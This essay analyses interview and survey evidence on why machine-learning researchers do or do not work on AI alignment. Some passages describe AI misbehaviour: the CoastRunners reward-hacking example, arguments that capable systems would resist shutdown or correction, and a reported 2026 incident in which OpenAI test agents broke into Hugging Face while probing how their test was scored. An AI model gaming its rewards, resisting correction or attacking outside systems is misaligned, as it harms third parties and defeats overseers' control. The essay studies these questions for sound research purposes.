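The difference between academics and others is just as fragile, because it depends on the three people already working on alignment, all of whom were academics. Counting only people who were interested but not already working on it, the shares were 10 of 37 academics and 3 of 11 others, or 27% of each group.

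### What they wanted from their colleagues

Gates also asked some interviewees what attitudes and beliefs about AI they would like their colleagues to have. Of the 41 who answered, the team tagged 18 as wanting colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. Thirteen wanted colleagues to have better-informed opinions about advanced AI, 13 said that AI was overhyped, and 10 would change nothing. Some gave more than one answer.

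This is the closest the interviews come to the AI Impacts question about priority, and here too support for other people being concerned is much higher than interest in doing alignment research oneself. The share, 18 of 41 (44%), is higher than either estimate of interest in alignment work. But the tag combines ethics with safety, and general remarks with specific ones. It would include a researcher who wanted colleagues to test their face-recognition software on darker skin as well as one who wanted them to worry about losing control of advanced AI.

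The answers also give little evidence of what the 18 planned to do. Wanting colleagues to care more about safety does not require anyone to change topic, since a colleague can care by testing a system properly before releasing it. Some of the 18 may have been safety researchers who wanted more people in the field, and others may have been content to leave the work to someone else.

Researchers who don't bring up the subject may still be interested in it. When Gates asked Duvenaud what he would change in his colleagues' views, he talked about news coverage of biased algorithms, which he thought had misled them. But he approved of how AI safety was developing, and he feared that if the field grew much faster, it would fill up with people who cared more about status than about the problem.

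## Do researchers stay away because they doubt the risk?

Doubt about the risk doesn't seem to be why most of the 35 interviewees who said no to alignment research in Gates's interviews did so. Of the 35, 29 had said at some point that advanced AI would arrive, and 25 had accepted the alignment argument. However, Gates usually didn't ask the firmest doubters about doing this research, and a person can accept an argument and still doubt that it matters much.

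### Will advanced AI ever arrive?

According to *Interviews*, 75% of interviewees said at some point that very general AI would exist one day, and 22% thought it never would. Many gave more than one answer, so the table shows how many people mentioned each date, and then counts each person once. In the second count, anyone who ever gave a very wide range is in that row, and everyone else is in the row for the soonest date they mentioned.

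| When will advanced AI arrive? | Mentioned at some point | Each person counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 13 | 9 |
| Very wide range | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 | 4 |

Nine of the 30 people who said "never" also gave a date. Gates checked four of these cases, and each person had said "never" first, so talking it through seems to have softened some people's doubts.

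The people who thought advanced AI would never come mostly said they couldn't see it emerging from current progress. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* used similar reasoning to put it more than 50 years away. The neuroscientist said that AI was improving exponentially, but that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential", so growth that will level off looks the same at first as growth that won't. The neuroscientist thought general intelligence would need systems that perceive and learn at the same time, probably new hardware, and a much better understanding of what trained networks do. Gates replied that people had worked on AI for only about 70 years, and that DeepMind and OpenAI had got results from larger models that Gates wouldn't have expected. Gates thought deep learning might well go through a slump, but that AI's economic value would keep the work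 going.

Survey respondents expected advanced AI sooner than Gates's interviewees did. The 2022 AI Impacts forecast gave a 50% chance by 2059, 37 years away, while only 23 of Gates's 97 interviewees mentioned any date within 50 years. The format may explain part of the difference. AI Impacts asked for years and probabilities, so someone who thought advanced AI unlikely could still put a small chance on an early date, while Gates's interviewees could say "never" without giving a probability.

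### How many accepted the arguments?

Fifty-five interviewees accepted the alignment argument at some point, and 40 did not. Fifty-five also accepted the instrumental incentives argument, and 36 did not. Of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both.

The project counted anyone who ever agreed with an argument as accepting it, which raises the acceptance rates. Of the 95 people who answered on the alignment argument, 55 accepted it and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both in the same conversation. Counting those 18 as doubters would cut acceptance from 58% to 39%. The same change would cut acceptance of the instrumental incentives argument from 60% to 44%.

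Of the 55 interviewees who accepted the alignment argument, 30 had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. Acceptance varied more by research area than by prior knowledge of the subject. More than 80% of researchers in safety-related areas, such as privacy, robustness and fairness, accepted the argument, but fewer than half of those in computer vision or language processing did. Each group had 11 to 19 members, so the differences are rough estimates.

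### The objections and the replies

Most interviewees answered on the spot. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that the randomly chosen researchers' arguments were generally less carefully thought through than those of the five recommended researchers. *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide by Trötzmüller and Gates, pairs the most frequent objections with counterarguments, and most of both come from the interviews. Trötzmüller, who wrote most of the guide, has reservations about how rigorous the arguments are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, contains some written versions of the objections. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

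One common objection was that people will solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, though the project's tag for it covers a very mixed set of remarks. Some people who know the field well agree. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of the Alignment Newsletter, summarises AI Impacts' conversations with four researchers who expected people to solve AI safety "by default". ("Longtermists" are people who give great moral weight to the far future.) The four found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely. One of them was the newsletter's author, so this belief evidently doesn't stop everyone from spending time on alignment.

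Gates (2022), in a talk to computer scientists called *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, replied that AI companies may lack the economic incentive to align their systems with human values, which change over time and are hard to specify. The disagreement is largely about whether the kind of alignment that sells products is the kind that powerful systems would need. A company gains more from making its chatbot follow instructions than from checking how a much more capable successor would react if someone tried to switch it off.

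Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Employees, companies and governments all pursue goals that other people don't share, and the damage is usually limited, so a misaligned AI might do no more harm than a misaligned person. This is reasonable if AI systems stay about as powerful as people and about as easy to restrain, but Gates gave reasons in the talk to expect otherwise. A general AI could copy itself far more easily than a person can, earn money online, buy more computing power and improve its own code.

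Some interviewees expected designers to choose a good objective. Gates's example of how this can go wrong is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Designers trained an AI to play it by rewarding it for points, assuming that a boat that scored well would also race well. The AI instead went round in circles in a corner of the course, collecting bonus items as they reappeared, because this earned more points than racing.

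The example also shows why other interviewees trusted testing, since the designers only had to watch the boat to see what was wrong. Gates answered that trial and error might fail with very general systems. If the instrumental incentives argument is right, a system with a slightly wrong objective would resist correction, so designers "may only have one shot". A researcher who rejects that argument has little reason to accept this reply. The neuroscientist worried about testing for a simpler reason. Researchers can manipulate an image so that a network gives a bizarre answer, which suggested to the neuroscientist that "these systems are not really doing what we think they're doing". A system could therefore pass its tests for the wrong reasons without any incentive to deceive.

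Another objection was that an AI system doesn't need perfect alignment to be safe. This could be true if small errors in alignment do only small harm, but a nearly aligned system could still be dangerous if Russell is right that capable systems push whatever their designers left out to an extreme.

People who rejected the instrumental incentives argument mostly said that designers would not choose an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people or other AI systems would oversee the system. Gates answered the first objection with Russell's remark about a robot sent to get coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, so designers would have to prevent the behaviour deliberately. The reply assumes that the system plans ahead in pursuit of goals, which some researchers doubt. One of Field's respondents wrote that language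 models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

Seventeen interviewees worried more about misuse than about misalignment, and 11 thought advanced AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Another of Field's respondents said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". These objections are of a different kind, because people who hold them can accept every step of the alignment argument and still rank misalignment below other problems. Gates called alignment relatively neglected compared with the risks of narrower systems, which is a reason to think an extra researcher would achieve more by working on alignment. But this is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks misalignment is a remote possibility.

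### How common are these doubts?

Gates's tag counts can't measure how common each objection was, but Field asked all respondents about the same objections. Field used Claude, a language model, to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into statements for respondents to rate on a five-point scale. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. In the statements, "AGI" meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

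| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |
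| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

Around four in ten respondents held each of the main doubts, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people generally overstate the risks.

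Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the academic term for the idea behind the instrumental incentives argument, or knew it only by name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% for the alignment problem. Respondents who knew more were less sceptical. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

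This is fairly weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes doubt. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about alignment. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through a Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. The safety researchers know the terms and fear the risk, which probably strengthens the correlation. On average, they rated the claim that the risks are overstated 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them.

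Many respondents also believed the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. While 51% thought that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This fits with the 30 interviewees who accepted the alignment argument without having heard of alignment.

Field also ran an experiment on whether reading about the risk changes people's minds. Respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random:

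- an excerpt in which Russell summarises fears about alignment
- an essay by Bill Joy that warns mainly about other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which left out AGI and existential risk and served as the comparison

They rated the nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, if doubt came mainly from a lack of information, a good summary should have had a clearer effect.

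### Did doubters say no more often?

Gates's project compared each interviewee's beliefs with their answer about working on alignment. The published percentages are enough to work out how many people were in each group.

| Belief | People | No usable answer about work | Said no | Interested or already working | Interested or working, as a share of usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will come | 73 | 28 | 29 | 16 | 36% |
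| Advanced AI will never come | 21 | 16 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Accepted the alignment argument | 55 | 18 | 25 | 12 | 32% |
| Did not accept it | 40 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Accepted the instrumental incentives argument | 55 | 14 | 27 | 14 | 34% |
| Did not accept it | 36 | 28 | 6 | 2 | 25% |

Of the 21 people who said that advanced AI would never come, only five gave a usable answer about their interest in alignment research, and none of the five was interested. Gates concludes that expecting advanced AI is roughly a prerequisite for concern about it. This makes sense, but the table adds little support, because all five would have said no about one time in eight even if this belief made no difference.

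Similarly, among the people who expected advanced AI, those who expected it later were less interested, and those who put it more than 200 years away were about as uninterested as those who said never. Still, 29 of the 45 people who expected advanced AI and gave a usable answer said no.

Accepting the alignment argument made almost no difference to whether people would work on alignment. Among people who gave usable answers on both points, 68% of those who accepted the argument and 69% of those who did not said no to working on alignment. At face value, this means persuading researchers of the argument would not produce more alignment researchers.

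The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Gates skipped the question with many doubters to avoid frustrating them, so two thirds of those who did not accept the argument have no usable answer, compared with a third of those who did. The 13 doubters who answered were probably the more receptive ones. With so few people, sampling error alone means the true share of interested doubters could be anywhere from about 13% to 58%. At least 18 of the people who accepted the argument also rejected it at some point, so the two groups overlap in their views.

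If we instead assume that everyone without a usable answer would have said no, 22% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 10% of those who did not accept it. The true gap is probably somewhere between zero and these 12 points. Gates concludes that people's answers about working on alignment don't correlate with their sympathy for the arguments, but thinks they would have correlated slightly more without the selective questioning. Under either assumption, at least two thirds of those who accepted the argument were not interested in working on alignment.

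Some of those people may still have doubted the risk in another way. Gates asked what they thought of the argument, but not how likely the danger was or how soon it would come. The neuroscientist "completely" agreed with the alignment argument but expected advanced AI to be more than 50 years away. Researchers like this count as accepting the argument, even though they have a good reason to leave the problem to someone else. This position may be common, since 42% of Field's respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

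### Did interest in safety work rise as doubts fell?

If doubt keeps researchers away, interest in safety work should have grown as more of them came to expect advanced AI soon. AI Impacts tracks these expectations by asking researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for machines that outperform people at every task. According to Gates, researchers in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI in about 45 years.

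| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away | Want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2061 | 45 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 72% |

Most of the rise in support for more safety research came before 2022, while the forecast date barely moved. Between 2022 and 2024, the date moved 17 years closer, but support rose by only three points. Expecting advanced AI sooner does not seem to be what made researchers want more safety research.

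Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. This probably exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. On one wording of the question, just over half of respondents already gave at least 10% in 2023.

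The share of conference papers about safety, the closest available measure of what researchers did, grew about eightfold between 2022 and 2026. Researchers may have moved into safety because they became more worried, because ChatGPT and its successors gave them systems to study, or because companies wanted models that follow instructions. Alignment training, one of the largest topics in the count, is useful to anyone selling a chatbot, and a researcher can publish on it without being any more worried about advanced AI than in 2022.

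## Do researchers lack a safety problem that fits their work?

Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 said they lacked a safety problem that fit their work. Those who were open to alignment research mostly wanted a specific question they could tackle with their existing skills, and those who declined often said the problem was someone else's to solve. Safety researchers can now offer newcomers many more specific questions. But good questions aren't always enough, as one interviewee had several and found them unsatisfying.

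### What people said they would need

The 13 interested people variously said they would need incentives, more knowledge of the problem, or a specific research question. Incentives largely concern careers and funding, while the other two needs concern the research itself. People commonly wanted to know what alignment research covered and where it overlapped with their own work.

The arguments they had just heard didn't answer that. The story of the AI chief executive's misleading memo might convince a researcher that there is a problem, but it doesn't suggest an experiment. To design one, she needs a system to study, a measure of success and a baseline. She could, for example, train a language model to summarise plans for a reviewer who can reject them, and count how often the summaries omit facts that would lead to rejection. Someone who already trains models to summarise text could start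 on this within weeks, but someone who proves theorems about optimisation would need a different question.

The people who said no had other reasons, which *Interviews* lists in this order:

- The problem was not theirs to address, because they had other research priorities, interests, skills or positions.
- They would need to see examples of these risks in current systems.
- They were not at the forefront of such research, so they would not be a good fit.

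"Not my problem" covers several obstacles that need different remedies. A researcher who lacks the skills can learn them, and one with other priorities might respond to a better argument, but neither training nor argument helps someone who finds the subject dull. A researcher's position matters most when they can't choose their own topics, as with a PhD student whose supervisor has a grant for something else. Professors have more freedom, though Gates mentions in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that they frequently say their graduate students guide their research. A professor who declines to work on alignment may therefore still supervise an alignment project if a student proposes one.

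Many interviewees also believed that society, the leading AI companies or governments were already taking care of safety, or soon would. Gates's team suggests telling such researchers how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the organisations building AI systems.

People who said they weren't at the forefront may have meant that only leading researchers could contribute. If so, the most accomplished interviewees should have been the most interested, but the team found no difference in interest by h-index or age, though with only 51 usable answers they could easily have missed a moderate one. Others may have meant that they had no access to the most advanced systems. David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor, told Gates that if he were trying his hardest to build AGI, he would be recruiting hundreds of researchers or running "massive experiments all day, every day" at a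 larger organisation. He had chosen an area that didn't need engineering on the scale of DeepMind or OpenAI. A researcher who thinks alignment concerns systems that only such companies can build has a reason to stay out of it, even if she has published many papers.

Seven interviewees made the related objection that researchers would need to know what type of advanced AI was coming before they could work on making it safe. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* did not raise this objection, but thought general AI would probably need neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose circuits behave like the units of a neural network and can adjust their connections as they run. If so, methods for controlling the language models of 2022 might not work on general AI, which would support the objection.

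This objection is stronger against some kinds of safety research than others. A tool for reading the internal workings of one type of network may be useless on another. But the difficulty of writing down what people want doesn't depend on the hardware, and Russell's argument that a system will push to extremes whatever its objective leaves out applies to any system that optimises well. A researcher could work on either problem without knowing what advanced AI will look like.

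### Did fit matter more than belief?

Gates thinks people gave such answers because they were asking themselves whether they had room for an alignment project close to their present work. Gates therefore advises anyone recruiting researchers to show them specific problems they can add to their current work, since general philosophical arguments can make it seem that they would have to start again.

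Responses from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which develops programs that handle human language, fit this explanation. Of those who responded to both of Gates's arguments, over 80% rejected at least one. Yet NLP researchers were the most interested group when the team sorted people by the research areas on their websites and Google Scholar profiles. They may have found it easier to imagine an alignment project. Duvenaud mentioned that Anthropic, an AI company, was already publishing alignment experiments on language models, which NLP researchers know how to train and test.

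Only six of the 12 NLP researchers gave a usable answer, though, so one or two different replies could have changed the ranking. The ranking also depends on how the team defined the groups. When the team sorted people by their own descriptions of their work in the interview, researchers in computing systems stood out instead, and only four of them had answered.

Gates's July 2022 follow-up is at most weak evidence against the explanation. Seven of the 28 people in the "no" category who replied said the interview had led them to do something new at work, compared with none of the 11 interested people. If being interested meant having room for a nearby project, the interested people should have been the ones to start one. But the difference could be chance. If both groups were equally likely to act, all seven would come from the "no" group about one time in 13.

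Some of the seven may already have worked on near-term safety and needed only a small change of direction to act on the conversation, which would fit Gates's reading. The "no" category included such people. Gates also suggests that a new action could mean getting a colleague involved, which requires no change to one's own research. The follow-up question was yes-or-no, so we can't tell from the counts which of these explanations apply.

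### From agreement to "no" in one interview

The neuroscientist agreed with the alignment argument but still declined to work on the problem. They were less direct about instrumental incentives. They found it "pretty ridiculous" to give an AI chief executive the objective of maximising profit instead of people's happiness, but thought that even a better objective could go wrong in very many ways, because simple objectives have pathological results in large, complex systems.

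Gates then explained the term "AI alignment", which was new to the neuroscientist, and added that a system that was as clever as people and worked against them could threaten humanity's existence. The neuroscientist did not dispute this, and expected failures like those of image-recognition networks to be "much, much, much worse" in a general AI that dealt with people over long periods.

By 33 minutes into the conversation, the neuroscientist had accepted most of what Gates had argued. Gates said that a community was working on alignment and that money was available, then asked what would cause the neuroscientist to work on preventing long-term risks. The neuroscientist said it would help to have strong evidence that the field was heading for an existential risk in the next few years, and to feel that their own work was actively contributing to the problem.

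Gates replied that computational neuroscience was unlikely to contribute much to the danger, and that the danger was unlikely to arrive within a couple of years, mentioning an estimate of about 2060 for advanced AI. The neuroscientist then said that people who understand these algorithms have "in some sense a duty to stand up to" such problems if they arise. But the neuroscientist had other "interests and priorities", and called this "something to get to eventually". Gates didn't press the point, and admitted to not working on technical AI safety either.

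The neuroscientist saw a danger but did not conclude that they should work on it now, partly because of timing and partly because they thought people should act on a problem if they are helping to cause it. Someone who thinks this way asks whether their work is making things worse but may never ask whether their skills could help, and nobody raised that second question in this interview.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what algorithms are doing, was a plausible fit for the neuroscientist. Earlier, the neuroscientist had complained that researchers don't understand their algorithms, and that companies and conferences reward small gains in performance over understanding. The neuroscientist even thought it unethical to advance general intelligence without understanding it. Gates mentioned interpretability as an example of alignment research, but only 37 minutes in, when the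 neuroscientist had already declined and wanted to know what the interview was for.

The transcript therefore supports only part of Gates's explanation. The neuroscientist did end by talking about existing priorities, but first gave timing and responsibility as reasons, and never asked for an alignment project close to neuroscience or complained that there wasn't one. A specific offer might have made a difference, or the neuroscientist might have turned it down for the same reasons.

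The reasons people give can also change within a single interview. Seven minutes in, while talking about forms of general AI that would be good to have, the neuroscientist said "my work is hopefully contributing to something along those lines". Twenty-six minutes later, the neuroscientist thought the field was not really contributing to the problem. Both could be true if the kind of AI that neuroscience might lead to is not the dangerous kind. The neuroscientist may also have simply preferred neuroscience and wanted a polite way to say so.

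### A question that nobody enjoys answering

Duvenaud had none of these difficulties. He was already worried about advanced AI and had specific alignment questions to work on. He told Gates that he and his collaborators would usually identify a problem, realise they could only describe it and demonstrate it "in a toy world", and write that up as the paper. He found this very unsatisfying because the point seemed obvious once he had thought about it for a while.

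One of his examples was how a system should learn what people want by watching what they do. If a distracted driver crashes, a system that assumes people always act on their preferences will infer that the driver wanted to crash. To avoid this, the system has to consider the driver's limitations as well as his goals, and estimate what he would have done if he had been paying attention. Duvenaud called the point "kind of trivial" but worth writing up. Almost every time he and his collaborators had an idea like this, someone else wrote the same paper and it proved valuable.

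Duvenaud also doubted that the larger problem had a satisfying solution. A system that tries to serve people can never directly observe what they want, and people may be wrong about it, lie, or be unable to express something important. Suppose the system suggests a change that it predicts will greatly improve someone's life, and the person tells it to stop. If it always obeys, it can't do much beyond the obvious. If it overrules the person, it acts like a parent who hopes they are doing the right thing. Duvenaud thought current approaches were "doomed", meaning they wouldn't make systems as aligned as people would like, but he couldn't think of anything better.

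Duvenaud's case suggests that some of the people who asked for a specific research question would have been disappointed once they had one. Researchers want problems that give them satisfying results, and his main area did that. He called it "a really fun niche" with technical advances within his reach. This is also a kind of fit, but it depends more on taste than on skill, and a training course wouldn't supply it.

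Duvenaud was also sceptical of the reasons academics give for their choice of research topic. He thought that everyone has to find a niche, most niches are not very interesting or important, and researchers then make up a story about why theirs will win in the long run. He admitted that he might still be doing this himself. If he is right, researchers who say "it's not my field" may often be describing how their careers happened to go, and showing them a suitable alignment problem may not change much.

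### What has changed since 2022

In 2022, a researcher looking for a specific safety question had few published examples to start from. The main conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. Each is about a question that reviewers considered precise enough to answer, and a newcomer can often begin by extending one.

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, surveyed 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They rated each area's importance and how likely work on it was to succeed. The results provide much of what Gates's interested interviewees asked for, which was an overview of the field and a sense of where progress is possible.

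The ratings are less helpful for judging fit. A problem that looks tractable to a specialist may take an outsider a year of learning the methods, or need computing resources that a university department can't afford. A list arranged by skill would be more useful to a researcher choosing a topic, because an optimisation theorist or a computer vision researcher could see which problems they could start on with what they already know. The specialists' opinion of what is important also won't persuade someone with other priorities.

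Examples of risk in current systems are also easier to find. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which tests AI systems, investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

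The Hugging Face attack is close to what the alignment argument predicts. The people who set the test wanted to measure the agents' abilities, but the agents attacked an outside company in pursuit of something else. This is a better example than the one the neuroscientist offered in 2022, altered images that fool a network. Gates had pointed out that those images are a little different from the alignment argument, which is about a system that plans towards a goal and may work against people along the way. A doubter could still call the attack a security failure that stricter isolation would have prevented. The attack also has less to do with the instrumental incentives argument, which is mainly about systems that avoid being shut off.

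Evidence of this kind matters because researchers once had to judge safety largely on argument. In February 2022, Duvenaud thought that argument was the only real way to show the worth of questions like AI safety, but also that "people should generally not trust themselves to evaluate arguments". By that standard, the interviewees who wanted to see the risk in a current system were reasonable, and they now have less cause to hold back.

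The other reasons have changed less. The neuroscientist wanted evidence of danger in the next few years. The latest AI Impacts forecast gives a date much earlier than the 2060 Gates mentioned, but still more than a decade away. People who feel they aren't at the forefront may have more reason to say so than before. An academic can read about the Hugging Face attack but has little chance of reproducing it without OpenAI's agents and test. And a list of problems or a report of an accident won't make alignment interesting to someone who would rather study the brain.

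It is hard to tell whether these changes have led researchers to answer differently. Gates's follow-up was in July 2022, before most of the changes. The statements in Field's 2025 survey covered the risks and the value of safety work, but not what respondents would need to do it. The growth in safety papers could mean that a shortage of good questions had been holding people back, but it could also have happened just because companies began to pay for the work.

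An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting Gates's question to a new sample of conference authors and offering a randomly chosen half of them a specific alignment project close to their latest paper. If that half agreed much more often, and some of them had started on the project six months later, lack of a suitable problem would be a real obstacle. If both halves gave the same answers, the better explanation would be that people prefer the work they already do.

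## How much do career and funding worries weigh?

Career and funding worries seem to weigh most on people who already want to work on AI safety. The researchers in Gates's interviews who turned down alignment work mostly gave other reasons. The evidence for this difference is thin because the large surveys of conference authors mainly covered beliefs and priorities, and the smaller career surveys relied on volunteers, many of whom were trying to enter the field.

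### Money and careers in the 2022 interviews

Of the 51 people who gave Gates a usable answer, 13 were interested in working on alignment. Some of those 13 said they would need incentives first, but they make up at most about a quarter of the 51. Among the reasons people gave for declining, the closest to a career worry was the researcher's position.

The interviews probably understate career worries. Only 22 people answered the question about what motivated them in their work, and Gates later dropped it. Later interviewees could still bring up a fixed-term contract or a promotion, but no standard question prompted them to. Gates also thinks the people who answered the cold emails tended to have time to spare, so researchers under heavy pressure to publish were probably less likely to reply.

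People may also dislike admitting to career motives. Duvenaud told Gates that his main motive was probably "status or something", but that he found it hard to think clearly about this. He preferred a university to a company because he enjoyed being asked for his opinion and being a bit of a public figure, and did not want to feel answerable to an explicit hierarchy. He called his choice of research area "almost a lifestyle issue", since he could develop ideas with a few colleagues without sacrificing his family life.

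These preferences can affect which safety research a person is willing to do. A professor who wants a small team and no boss could study how AI systems learn people's preferences, but would probably not join a company's safety team, even if the company had the most advanced systems, and a higher salary might not change that.

The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* blamed "the funding structure, and the incentive structure for the scientists" for holding AI back. But the neuroscientist's own reasons for not working on long-term risks included personal interests and not funding, even though Gates had just mentioned that the alignment community had money.

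So the neuroscientist explained the field's behaviour by its incentives, but their own by their interests. Both explanations could be right, because incentives can shape interests. Someone who has spent ten years getting jobs by publishing neuroscience papers is likely to find neuroscience interesting, and will give that as the reason for staying. It is hard to separate incentives from interests in interviews.

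A few other interviewees complained about incentives in the field. Gates's team tagged six people as saying that researchers focus too much on performance or on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. It tagged five as saying this and adding that ethics deserved more attention, and three as mentioning racing. The team did not apply these tags systematically, so the true numbers are probably higher. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates recommended the essay *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* and remarked that its section on incentives resembled things interviewees sometimes said, an impression from nearly a hundred conversations. The complaints were about the field as a whole, so they don't show how many interviewees had dropped a safety project for the sake of their careers.

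### The AI Safety Support survey

AI Safety Support, an organisation that gave newcomers advice and introductions, ran a survey on career bottlenecks in early 2021. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the answers of people in industry with those of people in academia. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about advanced AI.)

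The respondents were not a representative sample of machine learning researchers. The survey's organiser commented on the post that AI Safety Support had spread the survey as widely as it could, and that most respondents had no earlier contact with the organisation. The organiser estimated from the timing of responses that about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Most of these people presumably already took the subject seriously, so the survey is better evidence of what holds back people willing to work on AI safety than of why others never consider it.

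The post reports three differences between the groups:

- Academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry.
- Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and ideas for projects.
- People in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and "signaling value", which probably means how a credential or activity looks to employers.

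The comparison of what would help people covers 89 answers from industry and 31 from academia. With groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of 16 to 20 percentage points in an answer that is equally common in both. Only a very large difference would therefore be convincing, and the post describes the difference over funding without giving percentages.

The post describes the result about funding as surprising, presumably because academics have a reputation for worrying about grants. One explanation is that academics can change topic without giving up their income. A PhD student who moves from image recognition to interpretability keeps the same stipend if the supervisor agrees, while a software engineer who wants to do the same research usually has to persuade her employer or leave and find someone else to pay her. This fits the finding that people in industry were also more interested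 in jobs and fellowships.

Academics may also have worried less about funding because they were at an earlier stage. Someone who wants a reading list and a project idea has nothing to put in a grant application yet, and might worry about money a year later. This explanation fits the data as well as a secure income does. Looking only at academics who already had a project could separate the two. If they worried about funding as much as people in industry did, stage would explain the difference, and if they still worried less, a secure income would be the better explanation.

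Some respondents in academia may have been undergraduates, since many of them came from a video audience. Undergraduates rarely need research grants. Anyone with the individual answers could check this if AI Safety Support recorded people's degrees. It would be harder to test whether academics worry less because they know how to apply for grants, because that requires asking about past applications.

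The survey's wording may also have affected how often people mentioned money. *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, the organiser's reply to the people who answered, quotes one of the questions: "What would make you more efficient? Give us your wish list." People tend to ask for what they think a survey's organiser can provide, so a foundation that asked the same question would probably get more requests for money than an organisation known for advice.

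The organiser replied only to wishes they had useful suggestions for, so we can't tell from the reply which wishes were most common. One person wanted to work with someone, preferably more experienced. The organiser later recalled that many respondents, between 20% and 70%, had asked for existing help they didn't know about. Even at the lower end, a web page listing the available help could have removed an obstacle for one in five respondents.

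### What people planned to do after a safety course

The post on the Effective Altruism Forum also covers a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), an introductory course. Anyone who saw the announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers post, could take the survey. Of the 61 people who answered the question about their next steps after the course, the vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. Many planned to read further, or to apply for, start or finish a PhD or another degree. Only two said they would seek funding.

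Two out of 61 is about 3%, and chance error would allow a true share of up to about 11%. The other 59 may still have worried about money, since jobs, most fellowships and many PhD places pay, and someone worried about the rent could sensibly choose one of them. The answers show that people wanted an employer or a university to support them, and that few planned to apply for a grant and work independently.

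The answers also suggest that the next difficulty would be finding a job. If most people who finish a course look for one, their chances depend on how many jobs exist and how organisations choose whom to hire. More grant funding would help them only if they chose grant-funded work instead or if organisations used the money to hire.

### The path into the field in 2021

Interviews from 2021 describe these difficulties more fully, though mostly from the perspective of insiders. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* draws on conversations with about fifteen people who ran training programmes, did safety research or had tried to enter the field. The interviewer warns that the sample was not random, that it included some people the interviewer wanted to talk to anyway, and that very senior people are mostly missing.

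Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for the AI Safety Camp programme, said that funding was hard to get without personal recommendations, which put people outside American and British social circles at a disadvantage. He thought initial grants were easy to get, but saw no plan for long-term funding outside the big laboratories. He also said that leaving a career for a year could make it hard to return. He thought people in France were less willing to take that risk because their jobs were more secure than in the United States. Independent researchers in France also had trouble with taxes, unemployment insurance and renting a home without an employment contract.

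Toon, who had run RAISE, a defunct training project, thought he was in a perfect position to try safety research but did not want to "waste 6 months on getting nowhere". He said people needed guidance and a way to pay their bills in the meantime. Richard, who had held a grant for safety research and then left the field, called money the biggest barrier. An anonymous interviewee pointed out that grants were small compared with what people could earn in Silicon Valley.

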